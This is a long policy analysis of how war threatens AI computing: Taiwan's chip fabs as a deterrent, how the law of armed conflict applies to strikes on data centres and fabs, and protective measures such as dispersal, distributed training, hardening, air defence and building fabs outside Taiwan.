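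McKinney doubts that foreign suppliers' leverage would last. Chinese engineers have got further than many experts expected with deep ultraviolet lithography, the generation before EUV, and given time they might get captured machines to work well enough. The disagreement is partly about time. A captured fab would probably produce very little in the first year or two, but over ten years China might learn a lot from studying the machines, even if they never made another chip in Taiwan.

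In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable EUV machines if China invaded, and that the Dutch government had simulated such a case. McKinney sees this as a better version of the Broken Nest threat because a Dutch company has less reason to hesitate than Taiwan's government and there is less risk of an accident. However, he warns that a remote shutdown might fail if China had already cut Taiwan's communications. No government has publicly promised to use it, so Beijing cannot be sure that anyone would.

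| Way to deny China the fabs | Who decides | When production stops | Could the fabs restart after a failed invasion? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy them | Taiwan, or the United States | Immediately | No, new ones would take years | Beijing may not believe it, and it alarms Taiwan's public |
| Disable the machines remotely | ASML and TSMC, perhaps with the Dutch government | Immediately, if it works | Probably | Untested in a war |
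| Withhold parts, software and engineers | American, Dutch and Japanese companies and governments | Gradually | Yes | China may find substitutes |

Disabling the machines or withholding support would do much less harm to Taiwan if the invasion failed, which also makes these threats more believable. But none of the three threats would deter China from attacking if it only wanted to put the fabs out of action.

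### War games and intelligence assessments

Published war games reveal little about whether chips would deter China, because they usually begin after Beijing has decided to use force. For a 2023 study, CSIS ran an invasion game 24 times. American, Japanese and Taiwanese forces stopped the invasion in most of the runs, with heavy losses, but no player had to decide whether Taiwan was worth those losses. In CSIS's later blockade games, chip plants mattered mainly as users of scarce electricity. A game could test deterrence by letting the China team choose not to fight, but the players would still be mostly American experts guessing how Xi Jinping thinks.

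In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), which coordinates American intelligence agencies, judged that Beijing had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no set date for unification. It expected Beijing to prefer methods short of war if possible. It added that Chinese officials know an invasion by sea would be extremely difficult and could well fail.

The agencies named three factors that Beijing would weigh before using force: how ready its army is, what Taiwan does, and whether the United States will intervene. They did not name chips, and mentioned semiconductors in this context only as something a war might disrupt for the United States and the world. The agencies gave the three factors as examples, so chips may still matter. But if they had good evidence that the fabs strongly influenced Xi's thinking, this would have been an obvious place to mention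 it.

Three months earlier, the Pentagon had sounded more alarmed. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that Beijing expects its forces to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Its options include an invasion, missile and air strikes, and possibly a blockade. According to Focus Taiwan's *China may see full attack as best unification option* (2025), the Pentagon also thought Beijing might eventually see a full invasion as the only "prudent" way to unify.

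The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) describes the March assessment as an apparent retreat from the Pentagon's view and notes that the agencies did not explain their reasoning. The two documents conflict less than this suggests, because an army can aim to be ready by 2027 while its government has no plan to use it that year. Critics in The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) still think the agencies understated China's Taiwan strategy.

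All of this evidence is indirect. The published assessments leave out the secret reports behind them, and the decision to attack would rest with Xi and a few others. No known Chinese plan or record of a leadership meeting shows what role the fabs play in their thinking, so the evidence establishes neither that chips have kept the peace nor that they do not matter.

### Whether AI changes the calculation

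AI has made Taiwan's fabs more valuable to the United States than to China. Nearly all American accelerators come from TSMC, while Huawei has its chips made on the mainland. That gives Beijing a possible motive to attack that hardly existed in 2000. If AI proves decisive for military power, China might accept the loss of Taiwan's chips to deprive the United States of them, and it could do this without capturing any working equipment.

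Stopping Taiwan's fabs would be a slow way for China to catch up, though. Epoch AI's estimate implies that Huawei produces roughly 4 units of AI computing capacity in 2026 for every 100 that Nvidia produces. If Taiwan's fabs stopped at the end of that year and Huawei doubled its output every year, Huawei would make 8 units in 2027, 16 in 2028, 32 in 2029 and 64 in 2030, or 120 in total. It would need about four years to match Nvidia's output from 2026 alone, and American companies would still have most of the accelerators they already owned. Other Chinese chipmakers would shorten the wait, but China would be short of ordinary chips for its phones and cars throughout.

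This motive for an attack is more plausible if Chinese leaders fear what American companies will build in the next few years and only want to slow them down. Losing Taiwan would stop most of the growth in American computing, though existing clusters would keep running. But Chinese leaders would have to consider the danger worse than a deep recession and a probable war with the United States. There is no public evidence that they do.

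AI has made losing Taiwan more damaging to the United States without producing a clearer American promise to defend it. President Trump said in 2024 that China would hesitate to bomb Taiwan because "they don't want to lose all those chip plants". When he met Xi in May 2026, he had $11 billion of weapons for Taiwan on hold, and he called a war 9,500 miles away the "last thing we need right now", as quoted by Shalev. He has been more consistent about bringing chip production home. In late November the White House announced that he would speak on 4 December at the groundbreaking for another TSMC plant in Arizona, according to PBS News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026).

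## When the law of war allows an attack on a data centre or chip plant

Two bodies of law apply to a strike on an enemy's data centre or chip plant. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how states fight, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. The United Nations Charter governs whether a state may use force at all. An attack can comply with one and break the other. Neither has special rules for these sites, so lawyers apply the same test as they would to a bridge or a warehouse.

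### The two-part test

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective in Article 52(2). An object qualifies only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It contributes effectively to the enemy's military action because of its nature, location, purpose or use.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

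Every other object is civilian, and deliberately attacking it is unlawful. Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol. Iran, Israel and the United States have not, but the same definition binds them as customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them binding. The definition also applies in civil wars, so it would cover a war over Taiwan even if Beijing called it an internal matter.

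*When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a July 2026 Just Security primer, stresses that an attacker must apply the test to each object separately. Russia, for example, cannot treat Ukraine's whole internet industry as one target.

A commercial data centre is not military by nature, and its location rarely matters unless it stands on a base. Most cases therefore depend on its current use or its purpose, meaning what the enemy intends to do with it later. A site that stores intelligence or runs targeting software contributes to military action. Attacking it must also bring a military advantage, and weakening an economy or pushing a government towards negotiations is not enough. If the military use ends and there is no good reason to expect it to resume, the site becomes a civilian object again.

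### The AWS strikes

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, published in March, argues that AWS's contract with the Pentagon does not make its buildings lawful targets. The particular site has to serve military action, or be almost certain to do so. No public evidence shows that the sites in the UAE and Bahrain met either condition.

The data centres are unlikely to have stored US military data, because American rules require cloud contractors to keep it in the United States unless it is on Pentagon premises or an official authorises an exception. It is more plausible that they ran AI for operations in the region, since a nearby site responds faster. Other countries' forces could also have been customers.

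Iran said it had attacked the sites to find out how far they supported enemy forces. This weakens its case, because an attacker has to establish that before it strikes. Most lawyers think an attacker that is in doubt must presume the object is civilian. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual rejected any such duty from 2015 until it was revised in 2023 to accept it, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. The Department of Defense announced the change in *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*.

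Commanders are rarely completely certain that a target is military, and Just Security suggests that the acceptable amount of doubt depends on the target's value and the civilian harm a mistake would cause. RUSI thought it highly unlikely that Iran knew whose work ran in the two UAE buildings. If so, it is hard to see how Iran could have overcome the presumption that they were civilian.

The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two professors at the US Military Academy, gives attackers more freedom. It argues that a contract for the military use of equipment can be enough to show the enemy's intent, and that exceptionally powerful computers might qualify as targets because of what they could do. Just Security's July primer says the capacity for military use is not enough to justify an attack, and requires evidence that would convince a reasonable commander that the military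 use will happen. The stricter reading is safer, since almost any large computer could do military work. In any case, the Pentagon's cloud contract is not known to cover equipment in the UAE or Bahrain.

Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* on the law blog Opinio Juris, call Iran's strikes likely war crimes, whereas Just Security says too little is known for a definitive judgement. But Moffet and Travers say too little is known to judge the reported American and Israeli strikes on at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

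Moffet and Travers also argue that the Iranian strikes might have been indiscriminate even if enemy forces had been using the sites, because a drone cannot pick out the military servers. Most lawyers disagree, since they treat a building that is partly used by the military as a single target. Whether the strikes were a war crime also depends on what Iranian commanders knew and intended, and little is publicly known about either.

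### Retaliation as a justification

Iran described its July strike in Bahrain as retaliation for American attacks, and Ukraine said it was responding in kind when it struck Yandex sites. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Ukraine would have to show that each site was a military objective.

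Iran is not a party to the protocol, but customary law sets strict conditions on reprisals. A state must first demand that the violations stop, try other remedies and give a warning. It can take reprisals only against the state responsible. The United States had bombed Darkhovin, so Iran could not lawfully answer by hitting a civilian site in Bahrain.

### Buildings that soldiers and civilians share

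Even when a data centre is a military objective, the rule of proportionality prohibits attacking it if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no formula for this comparison, and governments disagree about what it should include.

When part of an indivisible building is a military objective, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as one, so they don't consider damage to its civilian parts when judging whether an attack is proportionate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, thinks that damage must be considered.

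| Expected harm | US and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Staff killed or injured in the building | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to a neighbouring house | Counts | Counts |
| Foreseeable deaths because a hospital loses its systems | Counts | Counts |
| Civilian servers in the same building | Does not count | Counts |
| Civilian data on those servers | Does not count | Counts if data is an object |
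| Customers unable to use a banking app | Does not count | Does not count |

If a building holds 10,000 servers and the enemy's army uses 100 of them, the loss of the other 9,900 is legally irrelevant under the American view. The Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* supports the ICRC's view that an attacker must consider the loss of the civilian part. That seems the better rule for cloud computing, where a small military customer may share a building with thousands of others.

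The disagreement matters less on a large campus with several separate buildings. Only the buildings in military use can be targets, and damage to the rest counts under both views.

The term "dual-use object", often used for sites that serve both civilians and armed forces, has no legal status. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue in *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* that the label makes attacks on civilian buildings seem more acceptable. They studied American air strikes in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018 and found that many supposedly military targets also had important civilian uses. In April 2017, for example, the US-led coalition hit what it believed was a weapons factory. The building was a former wheat mill, and a source later said that Islamic State had also been using it to distribute rations to civilians.

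Evidence from Hathaway, Revkin and the journalist Khan shows that armed forces often know too little about a building's civilian uses. It is weaker evidence that the "dual-use" label itself causes attacks, because commanders could have chosen the same targets without it. Hathaway and Revkin, without Khan, also propose legal changes. When attacking a building with both military and civilian uses, attackers would have to count the loss of its civilian functions, including long-term effects such as illness after a water plant stops. If states adopted this rule, an attacker would have to consider much more of the disruption from a cloud outage.

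### Whether data and backups count

AWS permanently lost some customers' data after the March strikes. Whether that loss matters legally in its own right depends on whether data is an "object". Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found that only 11 states had publicly addressed the question. Seven, including France and Germany, treat data as an object. Israel and Denmark do not, on the grounds that it is neither visible nor tangible. The other two want further study.

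In a bombing, the dispute over whether data is an object affects only how much civilian harm the attacker has to consider, because the building and servers are objects either way. The dispute matters more for cyberattacks. If malware wipes civilian records without damaging any equipment, states with the narrowest views of what counts as an attack might not regard it as one, and most of the targeting rules would not apply. Treating data as an object could also oblige a state to use a cyberattack on military files instead of bombing the building, if the cyberattack would bring a similar advantage and endanger civilians less.

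Backups raise a different problem, because destroying a server may achieve little if the enemy has the same files elsewhere. Published views differ on how this affects the test:

- UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, says the attacker should assess the military advantage without regard to backups.
- Just Security thinks there is still a definite advantage, but a smaller one, so less civilian harm would make the attack disproportionate.
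- The Lieber Institute article on dual-purpose objects suggests that copies elsewhere may remove the advantage altogether, in which case the site is not a lawful target.

UNIDIR's position is hard to reconcile with the words "in the circumstances ruling at the time", because a working backup is one of those circumstances. Just Security's approach fits the text better and allows for partial losses, such as when a strike destroys no unique data but slows the enemy's analysis for several hours. In practice, an attacker will rarely know where the backups are.

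### Precautions before an attack

An attacker must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective. Buzatu points out in *Bombing Clouds* (2026) that this is difficult with commercial clouds, because outsiders cannot see which work runs where. A building that processed military data may be running only civilian work two days later.

The attacker must also choose weapons, timing and targets that reduce civilian harm as far as feasible, and must give an effective warning if circumstances allow. Striking at night may spare most of the staff. The IRGC told workers and nearby residents to leave before its April deadline, which could have saved lives, but a warning does not make a civilian data centre a lawful target.

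### A cluster that trains a general-purpose model

Amazon's Indiana site helped to produce Claude, which American forces reportedly used in the war with Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar quoted by The Intercept, says whether the site is a lawful target depends on what it is doing at the time of an attack, not on its past work. It could qualify if it were then improving a model's ability to recognise military targets, or running the model for the armed forces.

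A cluster is harder to classify if it is training a general-purpose model that soldiers might use next year along with millions of civilians. An attacker would need good evidence that the armed forces intended to use the model in operations, and would have to explain what definite military advantage delaying it would bring. The advantage need not be immediate, but nobody can be sure how useful an unfinished model will be. In most cases the cluster should therefore count as civilian.

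The White House wants agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to private computing in an emergency. On the stricter view of purpose, a cluster covered by such an agreement would become a lawful target only if there was also evidence that the Pentagon intended to use that particular cluster. On the looser view, the agreement alone could make it a lawful target as soon as a war began.

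### A fab whose chips go mostly to civilians

A fab that regularly makes chips for an enemy's weapons or military computers contributes to military action, even if 95% of its output goes into phones. The share of civilian customers does not decide whether the fab is a military objective.

Just Security's July primer discusses Ukraine's July 2026 drone strikes on two warehouses of the Russian online retailer Wildberries, which President Zelensky said were supplying parts for drones. A warehouse met the first condition if it regularly passed such parts to the armed forces, but not if it merely stocked ordinary electronics that they might buy one day. By the same reasoning, a fab that supplies an army's weapons makers would meet the condition, but one whose chips an army might eventually buy in a shop would not.

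The legal case for attacking a leading-edge fab in Taiwan would probably be weaker than the case for attacking a plant that makes older chips for missiles, because losing the leading-edge fab would take longer to affect the fighting. China would have to show, for each fab, that stopping production offered a concrete military advantage in that war.

Proportionality might protect fabs less than their economic importance suggests. A war over Taiwan could cost the world trillions of dollars, but financial losses do not clearly count as civilian harm unless they lead to death, injury or physical damage. Deaths and injuries among the fab's workers would always count.

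The same test would apply if the United States wanted to destroy TSMC's fabs after China had captured them. It would need evidence that China was going to use them for its armed forces. If the plants could not run without foreign parts and engineers, destroying them might offer little military advantage.

### A data centre in a neutral country

Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025. An enemy of Israel might have had a strong military reason to destroy those files, but doing so would have meant attacking a NATO member that was not at war with anyone.

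Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, neutral territory is inviolable. A neutral state must not let a country at war set up a military communications station on its soil. But it does not have to stop either side from using its commercial telegraph and telephone lines, provided it treats both sides alike. No treaty settles which rule applies to a public cloud, which resembles a telephone network in some ways but also processes and stores data. A data centre reserved for a foreign army looks more like the forbidden military station.

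If a neutral government let a data centre store a foreign army's files, that army's enemy might claim a right to act against the site. Some states already claim a right to attack armed groups in another country whose government is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) calls this reading of self-defence controversial. The reading also requires an armed attack by the group, so it is hard to apply to a company that stores files.

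A strike on a neutral state's data centre would start an armed conflict between the attacker and that state, as Just Security says Iran's attacks on the UAE and Bahrain did. For the law of war to allow the strike, the data centre would also have to be a military objective. UNIDIR warns that attacks on computing in neutral countries could spread a war well beyond its original area.

### Industries that pay for a war

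The United States interprets "military action" more broadly than most countries. Its manual allows attacks on objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability", which can include oil exports that pay for weapons. Supporters cite the American Civil War, when the Union destroyed Confederate cotton because cotton exports paid for the Confederacy's arms.

Several other countries have supported parts of this approach. Hathaway and colleagues note that French, Russian and British leaders justified attacks on Islamic State's oil facilities by saying that oil financed the group. But most states and experts reject the general rule. They think the link between revenue and fighting is too remote, and that the same argument would justify attacking anything that produces taxes. Expert groups that wrote manuals on naval, air and cyber warfare also rejected the rule.

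Kraska (2025) argues in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea* that the standard is broader in naval warfare and covers war-sustaining industries and commercial shipping. Under that standard, attacking ships that carry fuel or chips during a blockade of Taiwan might be easier to justify than attacking the fabs.

The American position would give China an argument for attacking Taiwan's fabs, because chip exports help to pay for the island's defence. It could also expose American cloud companies to attack, because their taxes help to pay for the country's armed forces. Under the majority view, Russia could not justify its strikes on Ukrainian web hosts by the economic damage that ISW thinks they were meant to cause. It would have to prove its claims about military communications.

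### Attacking an AI project in peacetime

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use of force against another state. *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict* lists three exceptions: Security Council authorisation, consent of the state concerned, and self-defence. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers say this right also applies when an attack is imminent, as does the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*

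A pre-emptive strike is meant to stop an attack that the striking state thinks is imminent, while a preventive strike is meant to stop a danger that may arise later. Most international lawyers consider preventive strikes unlawful. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, saying that Iraq would use it to make weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

A strike on a rival's training cluster would usually be preventive too. Training a model is not an armed attack, even if the finished model might give its owner a large military advantage. The attacker would have a better case if it had evidence that the rival was about to use the model against it and that a strike was the last chance to prevent this. Fear that the model might escape its developer's control would be an even weaker basis for self-defence under Article 51, because the rival would not be planning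 an attack.

Some people want to change this because they fear that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would kill everyone. *Article XII* of the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence projects, and would authorise "Protective Actions" to stop them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that such actions could include narrowly targeted air strikes after all diplomacy had failed. Other signatories would not obstruct reasonable action, but would review it afterwards to prevent abuse.

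The draft's appeal to Article 51 stretches existing law a long way. A treaty cannot take away the rights of countries that have not joined it, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The Security Council could authorise force if it decided that an AI project threatened international peace, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

A state with a valid claim of self-defence must still obey the law of armed conflict. In peacetime, a company's cluster that did no military work would probably fail the two-part test for a military objective, however dangerous its next model might be.

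### Separating military and civilian computing

Defenders must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from enemy attacks. Moffet and Travers think this requires states to put military and civilian computing in physically separate data centres. They compare sharing a data centre to putting a munitions factory in a residential area. Just Security describes separation as one possible precaution, which a state can skip if it is not practicable.

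South Korea has a separate defence data centre. When North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. Amazon also sells the Pentagon self-contained modular data centres. A government that cannot separate all its military work could at least keep it away from hospital and banking systems.

Buzatu proposes that where full separation is impossible, armed forces should keep their data and AI models in strictly isolated parts of the cloud. Separation by software improves security but does little to protect civilian servers from a bomb, because they may still be in the same building as the military ones. Buzatu also wants governments, companies and civil society to clarify the rules together, as an earlier process did for private military companies in the Montreux Document of 2008.

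According to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), fully separating military from civilian work may not be feasible for many companies at present. Governments often buy the same commercial services as everyone else. The paper suggests labelling military work so that operators can route it to different equipment, and telling possible attackers which sites are civilian. The ICRC is also developing a digital emblem, an electronic equivalent of the red cross, for hospitals and other specially protected organisations. It would not help an ordinary cloud site with military customers.

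Armed forces have reasons to resist separating their computing from civilian computing. Israel argues that the large technology companies offer computing it could not get from state-owned data centres alone. A dedicated military data centre is also easier for an enemy to identify and lawfully attack, which is part of how separation would protect civilians.

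## Dispersal, hardening and other protection

The UAE has the most detailed publicly reported plan for protecting AI computing from attack. The Abu Dhabi company G42 is building a 5-gigawatt AI campus there with American partners. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a September Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, draws on six people familiar with the project. Four of them said the single ten-square-mile campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering underground halls and air defences, and one source expected blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling equipment. The most sensitive data, such as military data, might be stored inside mountains.

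The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, would stay where it was, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how the plan would affect the cost and timetable. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under "continuous review". The two accounts can both be true because the redesign mostly concerns the later four gigawatts.

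G42 has since made progress. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reports that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete by 8 December. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) adds that a G42 subsidiary was about to hand over another 100 megawatts in the emirate of Ajman. These reports support G42's statement about the schedule, but they are weak evidence about the redesign, since the company almost certainly chose both sites before the war.

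### Several sites instead of one

Spreading computers out limits what an enemy can destroy in one attack. Suppose a training run needs 30 more days and is spread over n equal sites. If an attack destroys one of them and the rest keep running, the delay is 30/(n − 1) days.

| Number of equal sites | Computing lost with one site | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Until the company finds another cluster |
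| 2 | 50% | 30 days |
| 5 | 20% | 7.5 days |
| 10 | 10% | 3.3 days |
| 23 | 4% | 1.4 days |

Splitting a facility among a few sites provides most of the benefit of dispersal, but each additional site adds to the cost because it needs its own power connection, guards and air defences.

Dispersal works less well against an enemy that can hit many places. Ukraine attacked half of Yandex's data centres within days, and Iranian drones can reach the whole of the UAE. More sites would still force Iran to use more drones and make it harder to knock out the UAE's AI computing before defenders could react.

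Dispersal protects ordinary cloud services more than it protects AI training. But the Lowy Institute's *When war reaches cloud, AI becomes target* warns that this advantage disappears when governments have deeply integrated classified systems into commercial clouds.

### How far training can be divided

Several sites can train one model in the conventional way if the links between them are fast enough. In Epoch AI's hypothetical run across 23 sites, the sites have 0.25 seconds to exchange results after each batch of data. A signal takes 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the fibre, and sending the model's 72 trillion parameters (1.15 petabits at 16 bits each) at six petabits per second takes another 0.19 seconds.

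Link capacity is a tighter limit than distance. An ordinary 10-gigabit company internet connection could exchange results in under a second for a model of only 560 million parameters, and leading models are far larger.

Large companies have much better connections. Microsoft has laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fibre for its AI network, which can carry up to 400 terabits per second, according to a company statement quoted in Lockwood's *Multicluster training*. That capacity is a fifteenth of what Epoch AI's run would need, but a model with one trillion parameters needs only 16 terabits per exchange. Nvidia has also tested training across data centres, using a 340-billion-parameter model and two sites 1,000 kilometres apart.

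Fast links alone don't protect a training run, because in conventional training the loss of one site halts all the others until engineers reconfigure the job. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google method that avoids this. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model on its own data. A coordinating program collects the copies piece by piece, merges the changes and sends back the result, without waiting for learners that are slow or offline.

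The researchers simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work. With conventional training, it spent 58% if the job could shrink to fit the surviving chips and 27% if it could not. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with the new method under these simulated failures scored about as well on tests as one trained conventionally without failures.

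Google has also used the method between real sites. Douillard reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation.

These are good results, but the models were perhaps a hundredth the size of the largest ones. The simulated failures were also temporary, unlike the loss of chips in a bombed building. Each learner has to hold a complete copy of the model, so a site still needs a large cluster of its own to take part. The operator would also need a backup for the coordinating computers, though these are much cheaper than the learners.

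An enemy could instead cut the cables between sites. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training at four sites with unreliable links. When each site missed 2% of the exchanges, the model's final error rose by 0.8%, which was within the margin of uncertainty. When long outages made sites miss about a quarter of the exchanges, the error rose by 16%. The model had only 22,000 parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to a large one, but they suggest that a short break in a cable would do little harm.

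Protection from attack has not been the main reason for any of this work. Microsoft needed land and power, and Google wanted to make better use of unreliable and scattered chips.

### Concrete, tunnels and spare equipment

Thicker walls and roofs can protect computers from blast, fragments and small drones, though probably not from a large missile. Much of the cooling equipment and most generators have to stand outside or draw in outside air, so an attacker can stop the computers without breaching the walls.

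Russia has tried cheaper barriers around its power stations and other infrastructure, including nets, metal frames and smoke screens. The oil company Rosneft admitted in a leaked document that many of these could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. Some Russian data centres have started to shield their outdoor equipment anyway. The head of one hosting company expected construction costs to rise significantly and customers to eventually pay the increase.

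Building underground gives better protection against bombs and missiles. Companies in the United States, China and Europe already run data centres in old mines, bunkers and caves, but most of these sites are far smaller than an AI campus. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a 200-megawatt hall inside a mountain would have to release about that much heat outside. Its cooling plant, power lines and fibre connections would remain exposed. An attack on them could stop the computers for days or weeks, but the chips and data would probably survive.

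Tunnels are a better choice for military records, which need little power, than for a training cluster. The UAE's reported plan seems to follow this reasoning.

Spare generators and chillers help when an enemy hits the electricity grid or destroys a single piece of cooling equipment, but they are expensive to leave idle. Some AI companies install less backup power than an ordinary data centre would have, because a training run can resume from a checkpoint. This saves money but leaves the site more dependent on the grid in a war.

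Data centres also face sabotage on the ground. A security supplier quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* described "an incredible uptick" in inquiries. Some sites have bought robot guard dogs, which might stop an arsonist but offer no protection against missiles.

### Air defence

The UAE redesign includes jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles, according to three of Reuters' sources. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and a Shahed drone some tens of thousands of dollars, but shooting down the drone also saves whatever it would have hit. A hundred Patriot interceptors would cost $400 million, or 1.3% of the price of Stargate UAE. Guns and small interceptor drones are much cheaper and often good enough against a Shahed.

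Supply is a bigger problem than price. The manufacturer delivered only about 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025, and many armed forces wanted them. An interceptor that guards a data centre cannot also protect a power station or an air base.

A successful interception can still drop debris on the site, and jamming can disrupt civilian aircraft and phones nearby. Under the law of war, an air-defence launcher is a military objective, so putting one beside a civilian data centre gives the enemy a lawful target close to it. The first UAE site is near an air base that hosts American troops and has been attacked in this war. The base's defences may help protect the site, but Iran has good reason to attack the base.

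### Safer countries

Companies can avoid many of these costs by building further from likely war zones. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* argues that the United States and China can keep most of their data centres at home, where only a very aggressive enemy would attack them. The Nordic countries offer cheap power and a cool climate, but the article warns that Russia could sabotage data centres there or attack them in a wider war.

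Storing data abroad also makes a country depend on its network links. In 2022, Ukraine moved government data to foreign clouds, out of reach of most Russian missiles. The Atlantic Council (2026) points out that Ukraine then depended completely on links that Russia could attack.

The risk has not driven large investors out of the Gulf. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that speakers at a June forum said major companies "aren't going to walk away". People at such events often have reason to sound confident, but the progress on the UAE campus supports their claim. The Gulf offers cheap energy and government money, and few other places have enough power for a multi-gigawatt site.

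### Leading-edge chips made outside Taiwan

Moving chip production is slower and more expensive than dispersing computers. The table lists the main plants outside Taiwan and China that make or will make chips for TSMC and its nearest rivals.

| Plant | Process generation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | In volume production |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
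| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm | Equipment due to arrive in September 2027 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan | 12 to 28 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Dresden, Germany | 12 to 28 nm | Under construction |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A, roughly a 2 nm process | In volume production |
| Samsung, South Korea | 2 nm | In volume production |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | 2 nm | Test chips made; volume production planned for 2027 |

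The first Arizona fab can make processors for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which use a 4 nm process. Its total output is not public, but AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) gives that figure for Apple, its best-known customer. If each of those chips were the size of an iPhone processor, about 550 would fit on a wafer, and Apple's orders would need around 15,000 wafers a month, or fewer if the chips were smaller. TSMC calls a cluster that makes more than 100,000 wafers a month a "gigafab", according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*, and it wants Arizona to reach that scale.

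TSMC is expanding quickly in Arizona. *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that work on the newest fab began on 4 December, with no public date for production. In July, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reported that the latest $100 billion of TSMC's $265 billion American programme would pay for at least four more fabs and for packaging plants. *TSMC Breaks Ground on Arizona Expansion* (Levytam, 2026) describes another $100 billion announced at the December ceremony. This is probably the same money, since GeekRadar still gave the total as $265 billion a day later.

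Packaging is the weakest part of the American supply chain. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) says TSMC will do advanced packaging in Arizona, and the American company Amkor is building a plant there that it expects to open in 2028. Until such plants can handle large volumes, most accelerators will depend on Taiwan even if their processors are made in Arizona.

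TSMC's plants in Japan and Germany do little to protect the supply of AI chips against the loss of Taiwan's production. They make older kinds of chip, mainly for cars, industrial equipment and cameras, so carmakers benefit from that protection more than Nvidia does.

Intel and Samsung have the technology to make accelerators, but customers would have to redesign their chips for a different process, which usually takes more than a year. Intel uses its 18A process mostly for its own processors. Samsung agreed in 2025 to make AI chips for Tesla at a new plant in Texas, but its main fabs are in South Korea, which faces its own military threat from North Korea. Rapidus, a start-up heavily backed by the Japanese government, has yet to prove that it can make large numbers of chips at a good yield.

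TSMC expects the extra cost of its new foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. At its revenue of $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the initial reduction would be $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter. The company can afford this, because its gross margin that quarter was still 67.7%.

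Taiwan News reported that profits at the American plants fell 99% in the third quarter of 2025, when the costs of the second fab were rising. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) found that the first fab was contributing to profits again by July 2026.

### Who should pay and who should give the orders

Companies can pay for concrete, backups and guards, but they cannot run a national air defence. Air defence requires deciding within minutes or less whether an object is an enemy drone or a civilian aircraft, and where the wreckage may fall. Ernst notes in *Drone Threat to Data Centers* that American law does not yet let private operators bring drones down.

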